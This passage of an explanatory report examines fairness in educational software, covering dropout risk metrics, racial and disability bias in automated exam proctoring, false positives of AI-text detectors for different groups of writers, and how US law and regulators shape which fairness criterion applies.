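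ABROCA measures only how well a model ranks students within each group, which is another limitation that more data won't fix. If a college subtracted 0.2 from every Black student's risk score, ABROCA wouldn't change, because the ranking among Black students would stay the same. But with one threshold for everyone, the college would offer help to far fewer Black students. Perdomo and colleagues found this kind of miscalibration in Wisconsin, where DEWS could have had an ABROCA of zero while placing white students ahead of equally at-risk non-white students. ABROCA also averages over thresholds that no college would use, and it doesn't show which group the model serves better. To find out who is missing out on help, a college has to compare the groups' error rates at the threshold it uses.

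## Is automated exam proctoring equally likely to flag innocent students?

Online proctoring software monitors students through their webcams while they take an exam, often at home, and reports behaviour that might be cheating. Many universities adopted it hurriedly when the pandemic closed exam halls in 2020. Unlike a dropout flag, a cheating flag can't help an honest student, so her main concern is whether the false positive rate is higher for people like her.

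### From webcam to suspicion score

*Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes live proctoring, where a person watches in real time, from automated proctoring, where software flags suspicious events for a person to review. Automated systems usually start with an identity or webcam check. Some compare the student's face with a stored picture (facial recognition), while others check only that the camera can see a face (face detection).

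When sign-in fails, the student loses time and composure before answering a question. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* describes a law student, Areeb Khan, who couldn't sign in to a practice bar exam. The software reported "poor lighting", but more light didn't help, and Khan began to suspect that his dark skin was the problem.

During the exam, the software keeps checking for the student's face. It may also track her eye and head movements, listen for voices and log what she does on the computer. If her face disappears or a second face appears, it records a flag.

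The software then combines these signals into a score. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues explain how one widely used product does this. Proctorio weights each type of behaviour and counts "abnormalities", which are differences between a student and the average of the group taking the exam. It then gives the student a suspicion level from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as high by default. Instructors can change the settings, even after the exam.

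Comparing students with the average disadvantages some disabled students. A student who has tics, or who can't look at a screen for long, will stand out even if the software applies the same rule to everyone. Proctorio's default settings didn't count unusual head and eye movement as an abnormality, but such movement still added to the score. Kwapisz and colleagues cite reports that systems flagged neurodivergent students for repetitive movements that help them stay calm, and ejected one student for using a zoom function.

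Kwapisz and colleagues also interviewed 16 US students who had official disability accommodations and had recently taken proctored exams. Many feared that the software would misread them. The worry made them self-conscious and distracted them from the exam, so the software could hurt a student without flagging her. A false positive rate would not measure this harm. The interviews don't show how often the software flags disabled students.

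### Skin tone and flags at Louisville

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022) measured flags directly, using reports that the proctoring software Respondus Monitor gave instructors. The reports covered 357 students in four large science and technology courses at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020. Researchers classified each student's skin tone from a photograph.

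| Average per student | Darker skin (41) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags of all kinds | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Share of exam time with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

Students with darker skin got about five times as many flags as those with lighter skin. "Missing from frame" flags account for about four-fifths of that difference, which suggests that face detection is the main cause.

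The software also gives each student a low, medium or high "priority score" for review, and lists students with high scores first. About 18% of students got a medium or high score, and students with darker skin were significantly more likely to get one. Black students also had significantly higher scores than white students.

Overall, the software flagged men and women about equally often. Darker-skinned women got 5.6 times as many flags as lighter-skinned women. Yoder-Himes and colleagues conclude that the bias is greatest against darker-skinned women, but this is less certain than the result for skin tone. The sample had only 24 darker-skinned women and 17 darker-skinned men, and the software detected their faces for similar shares of the exam (78% for the women and 81% for the men).

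To check whether the flagged students were in fact cheating more, the researchers watched the 298 recordings that were still available. They found possible cheating by 12 students, none of them Black. Eight of the 12 had low priority scores and only two had high ones, although 46 students in the full sample had high scores. Even allowing for the deleted recordings, most high scores seem to have gone to students who showed no sign of cheating.

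Internet trouble caused few flags, so it doesn't explain much of the gap either. Lighting may explain some of it. Students with darker or medium skin were slightly more likely to have light behind or beside them, which Yoder-Himes and colleagues say makes a dark face harder to detect.

The Louisville study is good evidence of a large bias in one product in 2020. Respondus may have retrained its software since, and other products may behave differently. The study by Kwapisz and colleagues is much more recent, but it describes students' experiences and has no flag rates to compare with Louisville's.

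### Which criterion can anyone test?

Comparing how often each group is flagged tests for demographic parity. The comparison is easy to make but hard to interpret when nobody knows who cheated. If the software flags 20% of group A and 10% of group B, it may be making more mistakes about A, or more students in A may be cheating. Equal flag rates don't rule out unequal error rates either. If 10% of A cheat, nobody in B does, and the software flags 10% of each group, every flag in B is false, even if every flag in A is correct.

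Researchers sometimes estimate cheating from exam results. Bergmans and colleagues cite a study in which scores in two online courses fell by 10 to 20% after proctoring began, which suggests that cheating had been common. But another study they cite found a much smaller difference and attributed it to anxiety. If monitoring makes disabled students more anxious, their scores could fall further than other students' even if both groups had cheated equally often. Researchers also can't tell from a fall in the average which students cheated.

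Calibration is even harder to test. Proctorio's suspicion level is a weighted total, so a level of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of cheating. A university could still check whether students with the same level are equally likely to have cheated in every group, but its only evidence of who cheated is usually the verdict of a reviewer who has seen the software's flags. Suppose 100 students in group A and 100 in group B have high suspicion levels, and 10 in A and 20 in B cheated. If reviewers trust the software and find against 30 in each group, the suspicion level will look equally accurate for both groups in the university's records. There is also a selective labels problem, because hardly anyone watches the recordings with low suspicion levels.

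An equal false positive rate is a more natural requirement than predictive parity, because an innocent student's chance of being flagged shouldn't depend on how many other people in her group cheat. Chouldechova's formula shows that it can depend on this under predictive parity.

This criterion is also easier to test. A university could ask volunteers to sit a mock exam on their own computers, in the rooms where they normally work, with nothing to gain from cheating. Almost every flag would then be false. With about 430 students from each group, the university would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 5% and 10%. Volunteers might be calmer than students in a real exam, so the test could understate how often anxious students are falsely flagged.

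Flags from real exams can also be informative if the gap between groups is large. When cheating is rare, nearly everyone is innocent, so the share of a group that gets flagged is close to its false positive rate. If the software flags 40% of group A and 10% of group B, cheating could explain the whole gap only if at least a third of group A cheated, even if the software caught all of them.

### A test with staged cheating

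Equal false positive rates aren't enough, because software that never flags anyone has a rate of zero in every group. Bergmans and colleagues came close to demonstrating this when they had 30 computer science students at the University of Twente, in the Netherlands, take a test under Proctorio. They asked six students to cheat and five of the others to act nervous without cheating.

With the default settings, none of the 30 students reached a suspicion level of 60, so Proctorio flagged no innocent students but missed all six who cheated. Because the sample was small, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 12%, and the detection rate as high as about 39%. The students who cheated were volunteers with unusual technical skill, and may have been harder to catch than most students.

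The false positive rate was zero, but the session-by-session results are less reassuring for honest students. The highest default score, 51, belonged to an honest student. Bergmans and colleagues mention another Dutch university's recommendation that staff review the top 20% of suspicion levels, whatever the scores. In this study, that rule would have sent four students to review, of whom three were honest and two were among the five acting nervous. With one of the stricter settings the researchers tried, three cheats and three honest students scored 60 or more. The study doesn't compare students by race or disability, but it gives some reason to worry about visibly anxious students.

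According to a Motherboard article reproduced on downes.ca, a Proctorio spokesperson responded by citing three other studies with larger samples. Those studies used surveys or statistical models to estimate cheating rates and attitudes. None was a controlled experiment, so they couldn't measure what share of known cheaters the software caught.

### Do humans decide?

Vendors also reply that a flag isn't an accusation. Proctorio titled a February 2025 announcement "Where Machines Assist, Humans Decide". This is a fair answer to some of the criticism. If the software wrongly reports that a dark-skinned student has left the frame, a reviewer can see at once that she is still there.

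A reviewer is less likely to correct a mistaken flag for eye movement than an error in face detection, because the student really did look away and the recording may not show whether the reason was a disability, a distraction or a hidden note. Human review is therefore likely to help less with flags that result from a disability.

Review also doesn't necessarily remove a difference between groups. Suppose the software flags 200 of 1,000 innocent students in one group and 40 of 1,000 in another. If reviewers clear 95% of the flagged students in each group, they will wrongly accuse ten students in the first and two in the second, which is still a ratio of five to one. To equalize the rates, reviewers would have to clear 99% of the flagged students in the first group.

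In the Twente experiment, staff who didn't know the students' roles reviewed the recordings. They identified one of the six cheaters and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students. The software, Proctorio, influenced where they looked. They watched a recording in full only if its suspicion level was above 30, and only spot-checked it if the level was 20 or lower. All the reviewers found watching whole recordings so boring that they switched to clicking on the moments Proctorio had highlighted.

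At Louisville, official records show that the software was never the primary evidence in a reported cheating case and was supporting evidence in only three. That supports the vendors. But instructors told Yoder-Himes and colleagues that they often rely mainly on such software to identify cheating and rarely report these cases to the university. These accounts are anecdotal, but if they are right, official records would leave out many of the decisions that matter. The researchers didn't collect data on how instructors treated the flagged students.

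Human review comes too late for a student who has already lost time because the software couldn't find her face.

### Robin Pocornie's case

Robin Pocornie, a Black bioinformatics student, took her exams using Proctorio at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU) in 2020–21. She said that the software often reported "face not found" or "room too dark", and that she had to sit with a lamp shining in her face. After complaining to the university, she took her case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination complaints. Its decisions aren't binding, and it can't impose fines or award damages, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022).

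In December 2022, the Institute found enough evidence to presume discrimination, the first such finding in a case about an algorithm. Its press release, republished as PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), sets out the reasoning. Pocornie had no effective way to examine the software, so she could rely on general research showing that face detection works less well on darker skin. Both sides also agreed that the software had sometimes caused her trouble.

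VU had offered the vendor's denial, an external audit that wasn't public, and login data that didn't adequately compare Pocornie with other students. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to produce better evidence. This shift in the burden of proof is an established part of EU discrimination law. According to *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), the burden can shift when discrimination is merely probable, or when the accused party refuses to provide relevant information. Without this rule, a vendor could defeat most complaints by keeping its error rates secret.

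VU then submitted a statistical analysis by one of its professors. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, reviewed the analysis for Pocornie's supporters and argued that it didn't prove the software was free of discrimination (*Monthly update on human rights & tech*, 2023). Proctorio, the vendor, says in its *Response to RTL Nieuws* that Pocornie got into each of her 15 exams within a minute, apart from one two-minute delay caused by her glasses. Those figures don't cover the times she said she had to log in again during an exam.

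In October 2023, the Institute cleared the university of discrimination in its use of the software. It found that Pocornie had no more problems than other students, and that hers came from things such as a poor connection or her glasses, according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023). The Institute added that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023) reports that the Institute didn't fault VU for failing to test the software for bias beforehand, since the university had relied on the vendor's information under the pressure of the pandemic.

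VU had also waited seven months to deal with Pocornie's complaint. Erasmus Magazine reports that the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination, but VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) mentions only a lack of care. The university apologised, and Proctorio then ended its contract with VU over the handling of the complaint, as it announced in *Our commitment to our principles*.

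Because of the presumption, VU had to produce evidence, but the final decision depended on Pocornie's own experience and did not settle whether the software makes more errors for Black students in general. If face detection failed at 10% of logins for Black students and 5% for white students, about 55% of Black students would still have at most one failure over 15 exams. Each of them could lose a case like Pocornie's, even though the software is twice as likely to fail for them as for white students. Glasses or dim light also don't rule out an effect of skin colour, because the same glare or shadow might cause more failures for people with darker skin.

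Outsiders have struggled to measure the general error rates. Shortly before the ruling, the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws tested Proctorio and found that it detected Black faces least reliably, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023). Proctorio reasonably objected that none of the test images came from a webcam, but it also refused to show RTL the audit that it said had found no significant bias. A university that uses the software could run a mock exam with real webcams, which neither Pocornie nor RTL was able to do.

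## Can plagiarism and AI-text detectors be fair to every group of writers?

Universities also run software on students' submitted work. Plagiarism checkers look for passages copied from other sources, and AI-text detectors estimate whether a language model wrote the text. Students can rebut a false plagiarism flag much more easily than a false AI-text flag.

### A source or a score

A plagiarism checker breaks an essay into short runs of words and searches for the same runs in a database of web pages, publications and earlier student work. It reports what share of the essay matches and shows each match beside its source, so a lecturer can see whether the match is just a properly marked quotation or a stock phrase. Errors may still affect some groups more than others. For example, a student writing in a second language may rely more on set phrases and so produce more harmless matches. Reviewers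 can correct this if they read the matches instead of just the percentage.

Unlike a plagiarism detector, an AI-text detector has no matching source to show. Chambers and Kelley (2026) point out in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* that nobody can therefore check its output against evidence. Reports from the two kinds of tool can look similar, but the University of Kentucky reminds instructors in its guidance that the tools work very differently.

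Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, sort AI-text detectors into three families. The simplest measure how predictable a text is to a language model. A common measure is **perplexity**. If the model gives the N words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If every word had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity because language models mostly produce likely words. Detectors in the second family refine this idea, for instance by comparing the predictions of two models. Those in the third are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero uses perplexity and how much it varies across a text, while Pangram and Originality.ai, also commercial, are trained classifiers.

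### How many accusations are false?

Suppose students submit 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by a language model, and a detector catches 90 of those 100. With a 1% false positive rate, it also flags 9 of the 900 honest essays, so 9 of its 99 accusations are false. If another group submitted the same mix of essays and the detector caught the same 90 but had a 5% false positive rate, it would flag 45 honest essays, and 45 of its 135 accusations would be false.

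The same problem can arise when the false positive rate is 1% for everyone. If a model wrote only 20 of a third group's 1,000 essays, the detector would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag about 10 of the 980 that students wrote themselves.

| | AI-written essays per 1,000 | Caught | False positive rate | Honest essays flagged | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 90 | 1% | 9 | 9% |
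| Group B | 100 | 90 | 5% | 45 | 33% |
| Group C | 20 | 18 | 1% | 9.8 | 35% |

Equal false positive rates therefore don't make accusations equally reliable. To lower group C's share of false accusations to 9%, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.18% for that group. Honest students in group A would then be more than five times as likely to be accused as those in group C.

As with proctoring, requiring the software to have equal false positive rates across groups is fairer. A misconduct panel still needs to know what share of accusations are false, because that determines how much more evidence it needs. Suppose the panel finds other evidence, independent of the score, that is 20 times as common with AI-written essays as with honest ones. Among flagged essays with this extra evidence, the share of false accusations falls to 0.5% in group A and to about 2.5% in groups B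 and C. A panel rarely knows these rates, so it should look for evidence that would be convincing even in the worst case.

A student also submits many essays. If the detector's errors were independent, a 1% false positive rate would give her a 33% chance of at least one false flag over 40 essays. But the errors probably aren't independent. If the detector mistakes her usual style for AI, it may flag her repeatedly while never flagging most of her classmates, which would be a serious failure of individual fairness even with an average false positive rate of 1%.

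### The TOEFL essays

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) started the dispute about group differences with *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by US eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them.

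If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, all seven would probably have agreed on no more than about three essays. Agreement from a second detector is therefore weak confirmation of the first, because both may be wrong about the same writers.

The 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the others. Liang and colleagues suggest that learners' limited vocabulary makes their writing predictable. To test this, they had ChatGPT simplify the wording of the American essays, and the average share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because ChatGPT had rewritten the essays, so the detectors were arguably right to flag them.

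The main comparison also has problems because the two groups of writers differed in age, country and task as well as native language. Liang and colleagues call their work a pilot study and note that most of the detectors were built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Still, they showed that several detectors in use in 2023 performed very poorly for at least some learners.

### Larger tests

Researchers at ETS reached the opposite conclusion with essays from the GRE. They built detectors of ChatGPT-written essays that were nearly 100% accurate, and found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. Such high accuracy leaves little room for unfairness. If a detector flags 0.2% of all honest essays, a group that wrote half of them can't have a false positive rate above 0.4%. But these detectors only had to recognise one chatbot's answers in one kind of test. *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays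 with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (2024) notes that accuracy depends on the context and on which texts researchers compare.

Turnitin, which sells a plagiarism checker and an AI detector, tested its detector on texts by native and non-native writers, with up to 2,000 short texts and up to 2,000 longer ones from each group. For the longer texts, which had at least 300 words, the false positive rates were slightly above 1% for both groups and did not differ significantly. But with samples of that size, the test would probably miss a difference between the groups if their true rates were 1% and 1.5%. The gap was larger for shorter texts, which the product doesn't score. Turnitin says all of Liang and colleagues' TOEFL essays had fewer than 150 words.

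Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, ran 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. English learners wrote about a quarter of the essays. Twelve of the 16 detectors gave learners' essays higher average scores, although Stowe and colleagues describe the effect as typically small. They base that description partly on an analysis that holds perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) constant. If detectors flag learners' essays because the writing is predictable, such an analysis removes some of the bias it is meant to measure. The most accurate detector, Desklib, showed almost no gap even without the adjustment.

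The gap was concentrated among non-white learners. Seven detectors flagged them significantly more often than other students, while only one flagged white learners significantly more often. Sample size may explain part of this difference, because the data included 9,443 non-white learners but only 1,221 white ones, and a smaller group needs a larger gap to reach significance.

Most detectors were slightly less likely to flag essays by Black students. But Chambers and Kelley cite a survey in which 10% of US teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI. Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino teenagers reported this. Some of that difference may come from whom teachers suspect rather than from the software.

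Chambers and Kelley examined claims that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI writing. They ran a 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and they had to infer who was autistic from where people posted. A newer detector could have a larger gap or none.

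The best commercial detectors now make far fewer mistakes than those of 2023. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including news articles, novels and résumés. None flagged more than 2.4% of the passages in any genre as AI-written, and Pangram never exceeded 0.8%. An older open-source detector flagged between 31% and 78%. Jabarian and Imas chose the detectors' thresholds using the same passages, which makes these error rates look slightly lower, but with ordinary fixed thresholds the commercial detectors still flagged less than 1% overall.

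Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by established writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), mostly fiction. Neither study used student essays or compared native with non-native writers, so a detector that rarely flags human writing overall could still wrongly flag a small group of students more often.

### Why the results differ

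The choice of detector matters enormously. Park and colleagues tested 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT existed. On the same manuscripts, false positive rates ranged from 0% for one detector to 100% for another. Professional editing by native speakers then raised the rate from 25% to 32% for one detector but lowered it from 17% to 8% for another. A finding that "detectors" are biased, or that they aren't, therefore says little about the one a university has bought. (One of the three researchers works for the editing company, and the study had no native-speaker manuscripts for comparison.)

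A threshold may also work differently for different kinds of writing. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, set a public detector's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on a reference set of human writing. At that threshold, the detector flagged 56% of formal essays by native speakers. A vendor's promised 1% rate may therefore be accurate for the texts it tested but far too low for essays from a philosophy seminar.

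In Smirnov's tests, fluent native speakers with a formal style were at the greatest risk of being falsely flagged. Non-native exam essays were much easier to tell apart from AI-written text. Both groups can write predictably, non-native writers because of a small vocabulary and formal native speakers because of polished, conventional prose, so these results don't necessarily contradict those of Liang and colleagues. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) similarly treats second-language academic prose as a distinct style whose recurring features make it predictable.

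Predictability is incomplete evidence of AI authorship. The proper comparison is the likelihood ratio:

P(text | AI wrote it) / P(text | a person wrote it)

Suppose a language model is ten times as likely to produce a formal sentence as a chatty one. The formal sentence is more suspicious only if human writers are less than ten times as likely to produce it as the chatty one. A simple predictability score ignores how likely people are to write each sentence. In Smirnov's tests, three such scores rated formal human writing as more AI-like than informal human writing, while two detectors that partly correct for this did not.

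Some of the measured gap may also come from the task. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) suggests that researchers may attribute to a group an effect of the conditions in which its members usually write. Language learners write many short, tightly prescribed exam essays, and a native speaker given the same task might write just as predictably. Knowing this would help a university choose better assignments, but a false accusation would be just as unfair to the learner.

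### Can better software solve the problem?

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that some errors are unavoidable however good detectors become. The argument uses total variation distance, which measures how different two kinds of writing are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For any detector and any group of students,

false positive rate for the group ≥ share of AI text caught − distance

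If 10% of students write so much like a language model that the distance between their writing and the model's is only 0.05, a detector that catches 80% of AI text must flag at least 75% of these students' honest essays. It would then wrongly flag at least 7.5% of all honest essays, even if it made no mistakes about other students.

The mathematics is sound, but Garland acknowledges that nobody knows how many students write like this. Given a detector's results, the formula also gives a minimum distance between a group's writing and AI text. If a detector catches 95% of AI text and flags 1% of the group's honest essays, that distance must be at least 0.94. The commercial detectors' results therefore suggest that most writing, at least in passages of a few hundred words, is quite far from ordinary AI text.

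Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 165 passages of scientific writing, which is highly formal. This also casts doubt on a broader claim by Smirnov, who found that none of 56 detectors was both fair to formal writers and good at recognising text from unfamiliar AI models. Smirnov acknowledges that companies can recalibrate their detectors using examples of formal human writing, so the trade-off may mainly affect public detectors.

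Garland's argument is stronger for individuals than for groups. If a university requires that no student face more than a 1% risk of being falsely flagged, and the student whose writing is closest to AI text is at a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI text. To protect that student without giving up on detection, the university needs evidence from outside the essay.

### What universities do with the score

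Some universities have stopped using AI detectors. Vanderbilt University disabled Turnitin's detector in August 2023. It noted that it had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, so with a 1% false positive rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them.

Lecturers can still decide that an essay sounds like AI after the software is turned off. Three expert readers in Stowe and colleagues' study did no better than chance at identifying AI text, although they showed no significant bias against any group. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a study with a much better result, where five people who used language models every day made one error on 300 articles. A university that relies on human judgement should find out how well its own readers can identify AI text.

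Universities that keep a detector can choose a stricter threshold. Jabarian and Imas recommend that an institution first set a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will accept. The institution then adjusts each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compares how much AI text the detectors still catch. In their tests, the detector Pangram met a cap of 0.5% and still caught nearly all the AI text.

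The cap should apply to each group separately. If 10% of students write in a second language and face a false positive rate of 5.5%, while everyone else's rate is 0.5%, the overall rate is 1%. Garland proposes that universities audit false positives by group. They could use essays from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, since almost any flag on those would be false. To distinguish reliably between rates of 1% and 2%, an auditor would need about 2,300 essays from each group.

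Garland also argues that a score should never be the only evidence in a misconduct case, and Turnitin advises instructors to use the score to start a conversation with the student. Drafts, earlier work and an oral discussion can all help, but they can also create new inequalities, because an anxious student, or one who writes English better than she speaks it, may defend her own essay badly.

The US case *Harris v. Adams* shows how much evidence other than a detector score can matter. In November 2024, a federal court in Massachusetts let a high school's punishment of a student for using AI on a history project stand while the case continued. A detector had flagged his work, but the school also had the document's revision history, which showed large pasted passages and less than an hour of work, and he had cited books that didn't exist. The court therefore didn't have to decide whether a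 detector score alone would have been enough.

### Detectors in admissions offices

Applicants usually have no hearing where they can show their drafts. Anderson reports that the Common App, an application form shared by many US colleges, treats AI-generated content as fraud. Yet some colleges encourage applicants to use AI to support their own ideas, and others allow AI proofreading. Applicants from poorly funded schools may have nobody to explain which rules apply where. Detectors can also affect honest applicants without flagging them. Anderson's students want to learn what AI prose sounds like so that they can avoid writing that way by accident.

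AI-written essays seem to be common in applications, as Isley and colleagues found at one master's programme, and this makes detectors look better than they are for honest applicants. If a model wrote 400 of 1,000 essays, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag 360 of those and 6 of the 600 honest essays, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be false. But an honest applicant who submits four essays would have nearly a 4% chance of at least one false flag, assuming independent errors. Many supplementary essays are also shorter than the 300 words that Turnitin requires.

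An admissions office that can't investigate a flag shouldn't reject anyone because of it. If the essay matters that much, the office could ask the applicant for a short supervised writing sample, with the same accommodations she would get in an exam.

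## How do laws, regulators and vendors settle which criterion is used?

Few laws name a statistical definition of fairness, but many affect the choice. It is illegal to pursue some criteria where the law bans treating people differently by race, and risky to ignore others where it bans unequal results. Where the law leaves the choice open, whoever designed the software or wrote the contract often makes it.

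### The Supreme Court and racial thresholds

In June 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the US Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had acted unlawfully by considering applicants' race. The ruling rests on the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which binds public universities. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies the same standard to private universities that take federal money. The Court called outright racial balancing "patently unconstitutional".

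Suppose groups A and B in the admissions example are racial groups. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal error rates all require the university to admit people from B with lower scores than people it rejects from A. A US university can no longer set different thresholds by race, which leaves it with the single threshold. The Court did not discuss calibration or error rates when it ruled this out, and universities may still measure both.

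The ruling lets a university consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, provided the university gives her credit for a quality such as courage and not for her race. Software that scores essays would have to make the same distinction. An auditor would find this hard to check, because an essay that reveals the applicant's race still does so after the auditor changes the race recorded on the form.

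Courts have been more receptive to parity between groups not defined by race. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld a selective Virginia high school's plan that, like a percent plan, reserves places for top students from each middle school. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. The Justice Department is stricter, and warned in a July 2025 memo that neutral-looking criteria such as geography may be illegal if an institution chooses them for their racial effect.

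### When unequal results were enough to investigate

Regulations under Title VI used to cover unintended effects as well as intended ones. Until the Department of Justice (2025) repealed the provision, institutions could not use methods "which have the effect of subjecting individuals to discrimination" because of race, colour or national origin. Lawyers call such effects "disparate impact", and versions of the provision dated back to 1964.

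An investigation usually had three steps. Officials asked whether a policy had a markedly worse effect on one group, then whether the institution had a good educational reason for it, and finally whether another policy would have worked as well with a smaller gap. Education officials had no fixed cutoff for the first step. In employment, federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. Applied to the admissions example, that test gives these results:

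| Rule | Selection rate (A, B) | B's rate as a share of A's | Below 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 60%, 20% | 33% | Yes |
| Thorndike's rule | 48%, 32% | 67% | Yes |
| Equal error rates | 43%, 37% | 88% | No |
| Equal opportunity | 41%, 39% | 96% | No |
| Demographic parity | 40%, 40% | 100% | No |

Violating demographic parity therefore triggered further scrutiny, but an institution could still win. A university with a single threshold would have had to justify it, and its best evidence would have been that the scores were accurate in both groups. The third step matches none of the six definitions because it compares the chosen policy with the available alternatives. A college could have been at fault for using one of two equally accurate models if the other had a smaller gap.

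An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to abandon disparate impact as far as they could. The Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules that December without inviting public comment, according to EducationCounsel's *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (2025). The Department of Education (2026) followed with a rule that took effect on 24 July 2026.

The government's legal argument is fairly strong. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court said that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, and assumed without deciding that the regulations on effects were valid. The policy argument is weaker. In its announcement, the Department of Education complained that demographic data alone could prove a violation and that this forced schools into "racial balancing", but it left out that schools had a chance to justify a gap. The pressure was still real, since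 the easiest way for a cautious school to avoid an investigation was to remove the gap, whatever had caused it.

Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) report in *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* that federal officials will now pursue only intentional discrimination. Mitropoulos and Hildonen expect a legal challenge to the rule. The *Sandoval* decision had already stopped private individuals from suing over discriminatory effects, so a student harmed by an unintended bias has lost the main federal route for a complaint about race. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* notes that unequal results can still serve as evidence of intent.

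This matters for software because developers rarely mean to discriminate. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told K-12 Dive that the repeal came as research was showing that AI in schools was "unintentionally harming students". Under the old rules, the gap in proctoring flags between darker- and lighter-skinned students at Louisville could have been enough to start an investigation. Now a student would need evidence that the university used the software *because* of its effect on people like her. Evidence that the university knew about the effect and kept using the software isn't enough under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a 1979 Supreme Court decision. Disability law is separate, so a student whose tics trigger the software can still ask for an accommodation.

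### The withdrawn guidance on AI

In November 2024, the Education Department's civil rights office published *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, guidance on how existing law applied to AI. It consists mostly of hypothetical cases that the office would probably investigate. The cases imply different fairness criteria for different decisions, though the guidance never lists any.

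In one, a teacher runs book reports through a free AI-text detector that makes few errors on essays by native English speakers and many on essays by others. It flags the only two English learners in the class, both of whom did their own work, and the principal accepts the software's result. The complaint is essentially about unequal false positive rates.

Another school sets punishments using a risk score based on its own disciplinary records. The school has punished Black students more harshly than other students in similar situations, so the software gives Black students higher scores. The principal tells parents to trust the software because it has no data on anyone's race. The office asked whether the school had treated "similarly situated" students of different races differently, which is close to individual fairness. If the school had, the office would ask for a legitimate reason, then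 check whether that reason was the real one.

The office applied the same test to a dropout model that treats minority status as a risk factor. An assistant principal uses the model's flags to exclude students from college visits, reasoning that they won't go to college anyway. The harm here comes from how the school uses the flags.

These criteria suit the decisions well. But the detector case includes no maximum acceptable gap in error rates, so a college couldn't have used it to set a limit for a vendor.

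*Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reported on 3 December that the department had withdrawn a document on AI bias, almost certainly this one. The department's own copy is now marked as rescinded. It was one of 118 documents withdrawn together, including guidance on the use of race in admissions (Knott, 2026, *ED Rescinds 'Outdated' Guidance Docs*). The department said it wanted to curb federal "micromanagement" and give more power to state and local leaders (Modan, 2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*).

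The guidance never had the force of law, so withdrawing it doesn't legalise anything. The July rule does more to weaken the detector case, because the school didn't mean to harm English learners. The rule weakens the discipline and dropout cases less, because they concern different treatment of similar students. Even in those cases, a complainant now has to infer the department's position from the statute and old court decisions.

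### What the admissions data can test

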